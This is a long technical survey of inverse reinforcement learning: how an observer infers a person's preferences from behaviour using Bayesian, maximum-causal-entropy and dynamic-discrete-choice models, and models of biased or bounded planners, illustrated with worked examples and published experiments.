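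The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before seeing any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' rule. In the exam task, suppose the exam is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0 to a student. The student would study with probability 88% if it is worth 3 and 27% if it is worth 0, so seeing the student study multiplies the odds on 3 by 3.3. After studying, the student would sit the exam with probability 95% if it is worth 3 and 50% if it is worth 0, so seeing the student sit it multiplies the odds by a further 1.9. The observer is then 86% confident that the exam is worth 3. If the student had studied and then skipped the exam, the odds would have been about three to one against it being worth 3.

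The result is a distribution over rewards instead of a single answer, which suits a problem where many rewards fit the demonstrations. The prior can also include knowledge about the task. For example, it can peak at zero if most states probably have no reward, or have one peak at low rewards and another at high ones if a few states are likely to be goals. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm is a special case of this method. It finds the most probable reward under a prior that peaks at zero, when the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy.

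An observer who only needs to act well can replace the distribution over reward functions with its mean. A fixed policy's expected return is linear in the rewards, so the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the distribution, is the optimal policy for the mean reward function.

Finding that average is harder because it has no simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through possible reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward, then accepts or rejects the change using the ratio of the new reward's probability to the current one's. Computing optimal Q-values from scratch each time would be slow, so the algorithm keeps the current optimal policy and revises it only when the new reward makes another policy better.

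Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases, the inferred rewards were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and policies based on them performed better. The method assumes softmax choice, which neither demonstrator used, so it worked despite some misspecification, although the tests used no human data. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian methods had worked only in relatively simple environments, while methods based on maximum causal entropy had scaled to image inputs and simulated robots.

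### Deriving maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, began with the same problem as the trajectory-level model, that many policies match the demonstrator's average feature counts. They again chose the most random policy, but measured randomness by causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the person has seen by that point. This measure leaves out the randomness of the environment, and that exclusion matters when outcomes depend on chance.

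Write φ(s,a) for the features of one step and f̃ for the observed average of their total over a demonstration. The task is to maximise E[−Σ log π(a|s)], where the sum runs over the steps, subject to E[Σ φ(s,a)] = f̃. Attaching a weight θ to each feature constraint gives

E[Σ (θ · φ(s,a) − log π(a|s))] − θ · f̃

The final term doesn't involve the policy, so for given weights θ, the best policy maximises the expected total of θ · φ plus the expected total of −log π. The first total is a return with θ as the reward weights, and the second is the entropy bonus.

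The solution starts at the last step, where the policy must maximise Σ π(a)(r(a) − log π(a)) with probabilities that sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives log π(a) = r(a) + a constant, so each action's probability is proportional to exp r(a). Substituting these probabilities back in gives V for that state, which is log Σ exp r(a). One step earlier, each action's reward plus the expected V of the next state is Q, and the same calculation applies with Q in place of r. Repeating this back to the first step produces the three equations.

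As in the trajectory-level model, the observer adjusts the weights until the predicted feature counts match the observed ones. Gleave and Toyer show that this is also a search for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, so a neural network can replace the weighted sum of features. The feature-matching argument no longer holds with a neural network, but they report that the method still seems to work well.

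Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the trajectory-level model's worst-case guarantee extends to predicting each action from what has happened so far.

In one test of maximum causal entropy on simulated demonstrators, a noisy controller made five imperfect attempts to hover a helicopter. A rival method performed poorly because it looked for costs under which the attempts were optimal, and no such costs existed. A controller built from the maximum causal entropy costs did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, when measured by the true costs.

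Another experiment simulated a mechanic working on a car that wouldn't start. The mechanic could test or repair one part at a time and cared to some degree about the owner's bill, the garage's profit and the time taken. The simulation added random noise to each action's optimal Q-value and picked the action with the highest result, which is closer to the optimal-continuation rule than to maximum causal entropy. The maximum causal entropy model still consistently predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the data. This suggests that a small error in the assumed rule doesn't necessarily ruin predictions, but the experiment didn't test whether the inferred priorities were right.

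### The same equations from bus engines

Economists had reached these equations much earlier. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust used ten years of records on 104 buses to infer the costs behind these decisions, including the loss of passengers' goodwill after a breakdown. In a footnote, he describes this as solving the "inverse" problem, eleven years before Russell posed it in computer science.

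In Rust's simplest model, only an engine's mileage matters, and the optimal policy is to replace the engine once its mileage passes a fixed threshold. But Zurcher had replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. The usual remedy was to compute the optimal decision and then add a random error. Rust called this "internally inconsistent", because it assumes that people plan as perfect optimisers and then depart from their plans at random.

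The same objection applies to the optimal-continuation rule, in which the student assumes they will sit the exam but sometimes skips it. The objection is weaker against a description of real people than against a theory of rational choice, because real people can be overconfident about their future behaviour.

Rust instead assumed that Zurcher knew things the records left out. Each month, every option receives a shock, a random addition to its value that only the decision-maker can see. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest total value, knowing that new shocks will arrive later. These choices are optimal but look random to an observer. Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice.

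To get a usable formula, Rust assumed that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. If the shocks average zero and have a scale of 1, the probability that an option has the highest total is exp(Q) / Σ exp(Q), and the expected highest total is log Σ exp(Q). That expected total is the value of arriving in a state before the agent sees its shocks, so it replaces V. Apart from the discount factor, the result is the maximum causal entropy recursion.

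On this reading, the student skips the exam 4.7% of the time because private reasons, such as a fever, outweigh its value. Reaching the exam is worth 3.049 because the student can respond to those reasons on the day. Rawat and Rust show that the entropy bonus equals the average shock attached to the chosen option, which is 0.191 here. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the two fields as having almost the same probabilistic structure but "completely different vocabularies".

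The interpretations still differ. Gleave and Toyer say that the entropy bonus lets an observer treat poor actions as random mistakes, whereas in Rust's model they aren't mistakes. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their policies. Both interpretations give identical choice probabilities, so choice data can't show which is right, but the difference matters for helping someone. For example, a tutor would urge a student to stop skipping exams if the tutor thought skipping them was a mistake, but not if the tutor thought the student had good reasons.

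Rust's algorithm solves the recursion for one set of costs, checks how probable the records are under those costs, and then tries better ones. On an IBM PC, each check took about four minutes. Economists later found a way to avoid solving the planning problem repeatedly, which Rawat and Rust credit to Hotz and Miller's work in 1993. Rearranging the equation for π gives V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s), so an observer who knows the value of one action can use its frequency to find the value of the state. If skipping the exam is worth 0 and students skip 4.74% of the time, reaching the exam is worth −log(0.0474) = 3.05.

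The shortcut depends on knowing the value of that one action. Rawat and Rust point out that without this knowledge, a reward of log π(a|s) for every action fits any behaviour perfectly. In the exam task, this reward is −0.12 for studying and −2.17 for not studying, while the true rewards are −1 and 0. The two reward functions differ by potential shaping, so they predict the same choices in the original environment but may predict different ones in a new environment.

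Economists accept these assumptions because they want to predict responses to changes that have no precedent. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied little, which leaves little data on how people respond to changes in it. Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish drivers' preferences using a model of how people buy, keep and sell cars. They calculated that combining a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions, but this prediction is reliable only if the model describes drivers accurately.

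### The case for modelling each step

The step-level model assumes that people choose each action using only the information they have at the time. Ziebart and colleagues' mechanic can't choose a complete list of repairs in advance, because whether to replace the battery depends on what the tests show. A doctor who orders tests before choosing a treatment can't plan every step in advance either. Both can have a policy from the start, but which trajectory follows depends on events. The step-level model represents this directly by conditioning each action's probability on the state the person has reached.

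This view also treats each decision as separate evidence. For the driver who sits in the queue, the choice at the exit is evidence of how the driver weighs queues against side streets, regardless of what the choice at the front door shows. Over many mornings, an observer can see which decisions fit a preference for saving time and which don't.

Because a step-level model gives every action its own probability, a demonstration doesn't have to be complete. If the record stops after the student has studied, the probability of the evidence under the optimal-continuation rule is 0.881. A trajectory-level observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways the student could have finished. Ramachandran and Amir's method doesn't need a complete policy or an infallible demonstrator, and it can combine evidence from several people. A robot that watches someone begin a task can update its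 estimate of their goal after each movement and start helping before the task is over.

Multiplying probabilities can also overstate the evidence. A person who walks the same route to work out of habit is as much a problem for this model as for the trajectory-level one. Rust's version assumes that shocks in one month depend on earlier shocks only through what the observer can see. If a student misses a revision class because of illness and is still too ill to take the exam, the model would count the two absences as separate evidence that the student doesn't value the course. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say economists make it to keep the computation manageable. Some methods allow shocks to persist, but they remain burdensome.

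The step-level model also assumes a very capable demonstrator. In all three versions, the person acts on Q-values that account for everything that might follow, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of relevant variables. Ten variables with ten levels each produce ten billion states. Rust could plausibly assume that Zurcher, after more than 20 years of maintaining buses, had learned when to replace an engine, but a student choosing a first university course has had no such practice.

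## The view that the model must include how people plan

Someone who smokes every day may sincerely want to quit. But both standard models treat each day's smoking as new evidence of what the person prefers, as they did each time the walker took route A, so an observer using either model would soon conclude that this person prefers to smoke.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use the example of a smoker to argue against the assumption that people choose optimally apart from random noise. They argue that people's mistakes are systematic. People hold false beliefs, plan badly and give in to temptation, and they tend to repeat the same mistake in the same situation. An observer who treats these mistakes as noise may predict very well when the smoker will smoke and still misjudge what the smoker values.

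Proponents of this view include the planning process in the model. The observer writes down a procedure that turns preferences, beliefs and limitations into actions, then uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations of these that best explain what the person did.

### Planners who give in to temptation

An ordinary discount factor shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay, so two future rewards keep their ranking as they come closer. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience, so the ranking can flip. With k at 1 per day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so they plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the $100 when the 30th day arrives.

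Evans and colleagues build this into a softmax rule that refers to itself:

P(a) ∝ exp(β EU_d(s,a))

EU_d(s,a) = r(s,a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′,a′)]

Here EU is expected utility, d is how far ahead the choice lies, and a′ is the action the person expects to take in the next state s′. When k is zero, this is the anticipated-noise rule. When k is above zero, the behaviour depends on how the person predicts a′. A naive planner expects to weigh future options as they look now, so they predict the next choice using delay d + 1. A sophisticated planner knows that the next choice will feel immediate when it comes, so they predict it using delay 0.

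In the paper's main example, two walkers, Alice and Beth, are looking for lunch. Both prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop, but the short route to the café passes a branch of the donut shop, and another branch is closer to where they start. Suppose a donut is worth 6, the café is worth 11, k is 1 per minute and β is high enough to ignore noise.

| Option | Minutes from the start | Value at the start | Value at the second donut shop's door |
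|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest donut shop | 3 | 1.50 | |
| Second donut shop | 4 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| Café, short route | 5 | 1.83 | 5.50 |
| Café, long route | 6 | 1.57 | |

Alice is naive, so she sets off along the short route to the café, which looks best from the start. Four minutes later she reaches the second donut shop, where a donut is worth more to her than a café a minute away, and she goes in. Someone who wanted a donut all along would have gone to the other donut shop, which was closer.

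Beth is sophisticated, so she foresees that the short route would end in a donut after four minutes, which is worth 1.20 to her now. The long route avoids the shop and is worth 1.57, so she takes it. If the long route took seven minutes instead of six, its value would fall to 1.38 and she would go straight to the nearest donut shop.

An observer who knows k and the value of a donut can work backwards from Alice's path to the value of the café. It must be more than 9, or she would have gone to the nearest donut shop, and less than 12, or she would have resisted the donuts at the door. Evans and colleagues treat k as unknown. Their program considers many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner, and computes the probability of each one given the path. From a path like Alice's, it infers that the walker either is naive and moderately prefers the café,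 or makes very noisy choices. A path like Beth's runs past a closed noodle shop, so another possible explanation is that the walker wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

The program can also infer that a person prefers the option they chose less often. Evans and colleagues gave it three lunches by the same walker, two at the donut shop and one at the café by Beth's route. It put a probability of 0.59 on the walker preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the trip to the café as noise. The probability of a café preference depends on the program's starting assumptions, and it rises if they make very noisy choice less likely.

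To check whether such inferences are sensible, the researchers asked people to make them too. In one experiment, 120 people saw earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café, then a path like Alice's or Beth's. They rated four explanations, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. In another, 71 people saw one of the paths without any background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The program's top three explanations matched theirs, but the only other category was "other", so the agreement is modest.

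In the last experiment, 27 of the 50 people who saw the three lunches (54%) inferred a preference for the café, a majority that chance could easily produce. The result does show that people don't simply count choices, since counting would favour the donut shop. But all three experiments test how people explain someone else's behaviour. If observers share a mistaken theory of temptation, a program that matches their judgements will reproduce the mistake. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

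Hyperbolic discounting also leaves it unclear whether the observer should serve the Alice who set off for the café or the Alice at the shop door. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) avoids this question by dividing the person into an impulsive system and a deliberate one instead. For example, the impulsive system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the deliberate system values the smoothie at 1 and the donut at −1. The deliberate system makes the choice, but its reward falls by ψ for each unit of reward it denies the impulsive system. The smoothie is therefore worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the person picks the smoothie if ψ is below 2.

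The impulsive system has less influence over a snack chosen today and eaten tomorrow, because it discounts the future more steeply. With discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one, the threshold rises from 2 to 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 falls between these thresholds, so they will order a smoothie for tomorrow but eat a donut today. The observer then has a consistent set of preferences to infer, provided the deliberate system's rewards are accepted as the person's real ones, which behaviour can't confirm or refute.

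Peysakhovich simulated such people on a grid containing a donut and a smoothie. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that they liked donuts, because they ate one whenever they started close to it. An assistant relying on that inference would offer them a donut when it would be better for them to be offered nothing. Fitting the correct two-system model showed that only the impulsive system liked donuts.

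### Choosing among familiar routines

People also save effort by choosing only among things they already know how to do. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and a taxi, and never considers borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be fastest. If the person takes the taxi, an observer who assumes they compared every possible trip might wrongly conclude that they enjoy riding in taxis.

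In Cundy and Filan's model, the demonstrator chooses from a list of options, which can be single actions or routines that run for many steps, such as "drive to the station". Each routine has its own policy, a set of states where it can start, and a rule for when it stops. The demonstrator chooses an option by softmax over Q-values, follows it until it ends, and then chooses again. This is a step-level model if the list contains only single actions, and the trajectory-level model if the list contains only complete trajectories and nothing depends on chance. Most people presumably fall between these two extremes.

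The observer sees a person's actions but not their routines, so has to add up the probabilities of all the ways the person could have produced those actions. Suppose a driver turns left twice. If each turn has a probability of 0.3 as a separate choice, the pair has a probability of 0.09. If the driver also has a routine for turning left twice, and chooses it with a probability of 0.2, the total is 0.29. The two turns may therefore be evidence of one choice rather than two.

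Cundy and Filan tested the idea on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 cells. The driver gets a reward of 20 for delivering a passenger and a penalty of 1 for each move, except when entering certain cells. There are up to five of these cells, and the observer has to work out which they are. The driver knows some routes that are useful but not quite optimal, such as going via their own workplace to reach a nearby landmark.

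As they saw more trips, an observer that knew these routines stayed confident in the true reward, while one using the ordinary step-level model became increasingly sure that the true reward was wrong. In a harder version, the observer didn't know the routines and had to consider sets of up to three routines, each leading to one of 16 cells. After five trips, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the step-level model. However, the simulated driver followed Cundy and Filan's own model, and the observer knew the right β.

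Their other test used real people. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The task was to guess from a player's clicks so far which of two articles, both at the same distance, was the target. Random guessing would score 50%. The step-level model averaged 62%, and adding routines raised this to 66%.

The routines were paths to the articles that players visited most, such as "United States" and "Europe". The best-fitting model had about 150 routines, and in it players navigated much more reliably within a routine (β = 3) than when choosing what to do next (β = 0.4). This plausibly describes someone who knows the way to a few well-connected topics and improvises from there. But the improvement is only four percentage points, and a method with hand-crafted features still did better. Cundy and Filan also left out games in which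 players used the back button, where players most clearly changed their plans.

### Planners who search a little at a time

Even models that give the demonstrator routines assume that it computes Q-values over the whole remaining task. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its demonstrator searches briefly, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

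The length of each search is random. In the main experiments, there is a 5% chance of a stop signal after each position the planner examines, and the search ends at the second signal, after about 40 positions on average. The planner tends to look next at positions where the cost so far plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost is low. It then carries out the partial plan without noise in its actions, so the randomness is in the planning.

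A planner that searches only a short way ahead can fail in a recognisably human way. One test environment is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one example, a player heading for the blue gem uses a key on the first door in the way, which brings the gem closer, but then gets stuck because the player should have collected two more keys first. A step-level demonstrator would have foreseen the dead end, which was beyond the reach of the short search.

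The observer's method uses the same shortcut. It keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and discards those that the player's moves contradict. It extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every gem before the player moves.

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the player wanted as the game went on. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the bounded-planner model's and 0.51 with the step-level model's. The difference was clear when a player turned back to fetch a forgotten key. People and the bounded-planner model switched to the blue gem, while the step-level model continued to favour the yellow one. Softmax noise makes it fairly likely that a player will undo an earlier move for no reason, so a step-level observer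 can infer little from seeing a player turn back.

The accuracy results are more mixed. Three-quarters of the way through the maze trajectories, the bounded-planner method ranked the true gem first 74% of the time. The step-level method did so 33% of the time, no better than chance, because its calculation of Q-values never converged. A version that was given in advance the states the player would visit scored 80%. In a small taxi problem, where the ordinary calculation converged, the step-level method scored 92% and the bounded planner 67%. The bounded planner's main advantage in these tests was speed. In the maze it took an average of 0.86 seconds per move, compared with 154 for the step-level method.

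Most of those trajectories came from simulated players. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a small test of their method on human planning, with five people who played 30 games each in two of the environments. At the same three-quarter point, the method identified their goals 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell a word.

In a larger study using the block game, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to guess which word a player was spelling. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters. Someone who sees an "i" placed on top of "nk" may think of "pink". If the player then puts a "t" on the "p", a sensible observer drops "pink", because a player spelling that word would have no reason to cover the "p".

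The researchers compared people's guesses with those of three models. The first evaluated every possible word, between 145 and 807 in total. The second only completed the visible letters. The third generated a few likely words and dropped those that would make the player's moves irrational. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions of guesses, the third model scored up to 0.36, against 0.31 for the first and at most 0.32 for the second. People scored 0.44 when compared with one another. The third model fitted best when it held only two guesses at a time.

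The exhaustive model and the best-fitting one assumed the same bounded player, so comparing them only tests limits on the observer's thinking. The model matched people better when it assumed a larger planning budget for the player, and slightly worse when it used a more sophisticated search procedure. This is some evidence against the view that limits on the player's planning matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may not picture the details of someone else's search when there are many possible goals.

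*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people inferred the goals and next actions of someone building with blocks. The paper's planning-based model had a correlation of 0.88 with their answers, significantly higher than any alternative. In another experiment, people saw blocks before and after a rearrangement and judged whether the builder had used one hand or two. The model closely matched those judgements too. People evidently have detailed expectations about how others plan, and these results make it more plausible that a planning model could interpret behaviour as people do. However, the results don't measure how well the model recovers a builder's actual preferences.

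### Deciding how much to think

A random search budget doesn't explain why people think harder about some choices than others. Resource rationality is the theory that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, so many apparent errors result from sensibly limiting how long they think. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe how to formalize this theory by treating thinking as a separate decision problem. The state is what the person has worked out so far. At each step, the person can either perform one more computation, which takes time and effort, or stop thinking and act on the best estimate.

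Suppose a driver knows the back road takes 24 minutes. The motorway takes either 20 or 26, with equal probability, and the driver could work out which by thinking about the day and the weather. Without thinking, the driver takes the motorway and averages 23 minutes. After thinking, the driver takes the motorway when it is fast and the back road when it isn't, which averages 22. Thinking saves a minute on average, so it is worthwhile if the driver minds the effort less than losing that minute. A driver who minds the effort more will take the motorway on a slow day and lose two minutes, but was still right not to think about it.

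A person who could do several computations has to choose which to do next and when to stop. The tools that solve Markov decision processes can also solve this problem. Ho and Griffiths describe how this approach was applied to an experiment in which people chose between three snacks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The model treats each moment spent looking at a snack as a noisy reading of how much the person would like it. It predicts that people will look longer at the snacks they value more, because those are the likely choices, and this matches what people did. An observer can therefore learn about preferences from how someone deliberates as well as from the final choice.

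Resource rationality also offers an alternative to listing human biases one at a time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that such a list depends on what psychologists happen to have discovered, and that a missing bias leads to wrong inferences. A theory that accounts for the effort of thinking can suggest new biases to test for and explain known ones. Habits, for example, let people avoid laborious planning when time is short. The theory also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer, which seems right when the goal is to learn what they would endorse on reflection.

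Softmax choice can also be interpreted this way. Cundy and Filan cite work by Ortega and Braun in which a softmax chooser starts out indifferent between the actions and has a fixed amount of energy, set by β, for finding out which are good. On this reading, the standard models already include a limit on thinking, and the dispute is over whether one number can describe that limit.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, argue that the model must include how people plan when their attention is limited. Their simulated driver chooses a few objects to pay attention to, plans perfectly as if nothing else existed, and then drives in the real scene. Each object uses one unit of attention, so the driver tends to leave out anything that wouldn't change the plan. Drivers can also have biases. For example, someone from southern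 California might habitually ignore ice that a driver from North Dakota would notice.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who ignores ice and asked whether a standard model could reproduce the driver's behavior by changing the reward. They gave the model the true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice, adjust the noise and change the discount rate. The best-fitting driver was much noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The original driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The researchers tried only a few kinds of bonus in one small scene, so a more elaborate reward might have fitted better. But adding a preference for ice is clearly a poor way to model a driver who doesn't see it.

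They also reversed the process, inferring the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from their routes. Biases about ice and traffic cones were easy to recover. A bias to ignore parked cars was harder to recover, because hitting one carries such a large penalty that drivers pay attention to them anyway. The method also worked in simulations based on ten real road scenes, but it needed about 12 minutes of driving from each driver. It assumes that the observer already knows the reward. The researchers say that testing it on human behaviour is an important next step.

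People can also plan well but forget what they have seen. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone who looks for a phone in several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it. In their model, a person's memory of past observations decays. The person forms beliefs from what remains, then makes a softmax choice using the best plan for those beliefs. In the simulated task, a walker looks at an object in one room, then has to remember it and walk to the matching end of a corridor. Fewer than 100 observed steps were enough to estimate how fast a simulated walker forgot. An assistant with this estimate could remind a mildly forgetful person of what they saw and tell a very forgetful one where to go.

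### The price of a richer model

All of these models need more computation, more assumptions or both. In Zhu and colleagues' model, an exact observer would have to consider every way the person's memories might have changed. The amount of computation grows as |S|ᵗ × t!, where |S| is the number of states and t the number of steps. With ten states and ten steps, this is about 4 × 10¹⁶. Their approximation instead tracks a fixed number of guesses about the person's memory, and with 1,000 guesses the figure falls to about 100,000. The approximation still requires computing an optimal policy in advance for every candidate rate of forgetting.

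Routines similarly multiply the possibilities to consider. If any stretch of a trajectory could be a routine, there are 2¹⁹, or about half a million, ways to divide 20 actions into separate choices. For this reason, Cundy and Filan dropped the few Wikispeedia games with more than 20 steps. They could infer an unknown set of routines for the small taxi grid but say their method wouldn't scale to the roughly 150 routines Wikispeedia players seem to use.

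Fitting can be difficult even in a small problem. The likelihood can have a single peak in maximum entropy models, but Peysakhovich found that methods that improve the fit in small steps got stuck at very poor solutions in the two-system model. Peysakhovich had to use a slower, broader search and compute a new optimal policy for each guess at the rewards.

The observer also has to choose the form of the limitation in advance, and the wrong choice can produce errors as bad as those from leaving planning out. Peysakhovich's model has naive and sophisticated versions, which differ in whether the impulsive system anticipates the deliberate system's future choices. When Peysakhovich fitted the naive version to sophisticated behaviour, the inferred preferences were as wrong as those from the standard model. The sophisticated version, however, got the order of preferences right when fitted to naive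 behaviour.

An observer has to assume something about how people plan, since behaviour alone can't separate preferences from biases. But Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that if the observer assumes perfect planning, the reward has to account for all of a person's behaviour. The observer then can't tell whether a doctor is aggressive or inflexible, or holds mistaken beliefs about a disease. They propose fixing some parts of the planner by assumption and estimating the rest. Their framework separates how a person turns observations into beliefs from how the person turns beliefs into actions, so that either step can be biased.

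A psychological assumption can also reduce how much data an observer needs. Ho and Griffiths describe an analysis of people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. Trained on all the data, a neural network free to learn any pattern predicted the choices better than every existing psychological theory. A model that mixed the classic theories predicted the choices equally well from far fewer examples. These were single choices with no later steps to plan for, and thousands of examples of such choices are comparatively easy to collect.

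## How each model counts the alternatives the person had

Trajectory-level and step-level models can disagree even when the environment is deterministic and the demonstrator plans perfectly. The trajectory-level model compares whole trajectories, while the step-level model compares the actions available at each step, so the way trajectories branch can change the inferred preferences.

### Three equally good routes

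Ziebart and colleagues (2008) illustrate this with three routes from A to B. Suppose all three have the same return. At the first junction, one turning leads only to route 3. The other leads to a second junction, where routes 1 and 2 separate.

A trajectory-level driver chooses among three equal options, so each route has a probability of 1/3. A step-level driver using the optimal-continuation rule sees two turnings at the first junction. They lead to equally good trips, so each has a probability of 1/2. Drivers who take the shared turning then split evenly again, so routes 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/4. The anticipated-noise rule gives the same probabilities, because choosing at random between two equally good routes doesn't make the trip worse.

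The step-level probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. If the three routes reach B by separate roads, a driver returning from B chooses among all three at once, so each has a probability of 1/3. On the outward trip over the same roads, route 3 is twice as likely as either of the others.

This effect is called label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences of data. A step-level model divides probability among the options at each junction, so a route gains probability from having few branches. This can even make a worse route the most likely one. Suppose routes 1 and 2 are each worth 0.5 more than route 3, and β is 1. Under the optimal-continuation rule, 62% of drivers take the turning shared by routes 1 and 2, then split evenly between them, so each route gets 31%. The other 38% take route 3, making it the most likely route. Under a trajectory-level model, route 3 has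 a probability of 23%, and routes 1 and 2 have 38% each.

The choice of model therefore affects what an observer infers. Suppose the records show half of drivers on route 3 and a quarter on each of the others. An observer using the optimal-continuation rule infers that drivers are indifferent. For a trajectory-level observer, route 3 is twice as likely as route 1, so

exp(R₃) / exp(R₁) = 2, which gives R₃ − R₁ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

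where R₁ and R₃ are the returns of the two routes. At the weight of 0.417 per minute from the earlier commute, this is like believing that route 3 saves 1.7 minutes.

A step-level observer can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If drivers use the three routes equally, two-thirds of them take the shared turning, and the observer infers that the routes beyond it are better by ln 2. This error grows with the number of routes beyond the turning, reaching ln 10, or about 2.3, when there are ten. More data only makes either observer more confident in its mistake.

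### Why maximum causal entropy gives a third to each

Maximum causal entropy is also a step-level model, but it agrees with the trajectory-level model here. If every route has a return of 0, the value of the second junction is log(e⁰ + e⁰) = log 2, because the demonstrator receives a bonus for randomising between the two routes. The shared turning therefore has a Q-value of log 2, and the turning to route 3 has a Q-value of 0. Their exponentials are 2 and 1, so two-thirds of drivers take the shared turning, and each of the three routes gets one-third of the drivers.

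The same thing happens on any network without chance. In the maximum causal entropy model, the probability of an action is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Without chance or discounting, Q(s,a) is the reward for the step plus the value of the next state. The probability of a route through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T is therefore

exp(r₀ + V(s₁) − V(s₀)) × exp(r₁ + V(s₂) − V(s₁)) × … × exp(r_{T−1} + V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1}))

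Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. V(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does the value of every other state between the start and the end. The value of the destination is 0, which leaves

P(τ) = exp(return) / exp(V(s₀))

The probabilities of all routes sum to 1, so exp(V(s₀)) equals the sum of exp(return) over all routes. That sum is Z, the normalising constant of the trajectory-level model, so the two models are identical. Gleave and Toyer prove it this way, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are the same when each action has only one possible result.

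The proof also explains why the backward pass in the 2008 algorithm works. The total it computes for each state is exp(V(s)), so the algorithm was already computing the action probabilities of a maximum causal entropy demonstrator. It is therefore impossible to tell from a log of routes whether a driver used a softmax to choose a whole route before setting off or chose each turn with an entropy bonus, because both drivers would take each route with the same probability.

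The agreement requires that there be no discounting and no chance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the log 2 at the second junction counts for only 0.9 × log 2 at the first, so the values no longer cancel. If all rewards are 0, route 3 has a probability of 34.9% and the other routes have 32.6% each. Gleave and Toyer can extend the proof to discounted problems only by giving later actions less weight in the likelihood. The proof also requires β to be the same at every junction.

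### What the taxi drivers did

Ziebart and colleagues tested the competing rules on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, then used a fifth of the rest to fit the models and the other 7,403 trips to test them. The map had more than 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route's road types, speeds, lane counts and turns. Each model predicted a driver's route from its start and destination.

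| Method | Share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | |
| Optimal continuation, likeliest route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Optimal continuation, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | |
| Trajectory-level model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning looks for costs that make the observed routes better than the alternatives by a clear margin. The trajectory-level model beat every other method by a statistically significant amount. Based on the difference in log probability, it gave a typical trip about 2.9 times the probability that optimal continuation did. The paper is inconsistent about whether these probabilities come from the training trips or the test trips.

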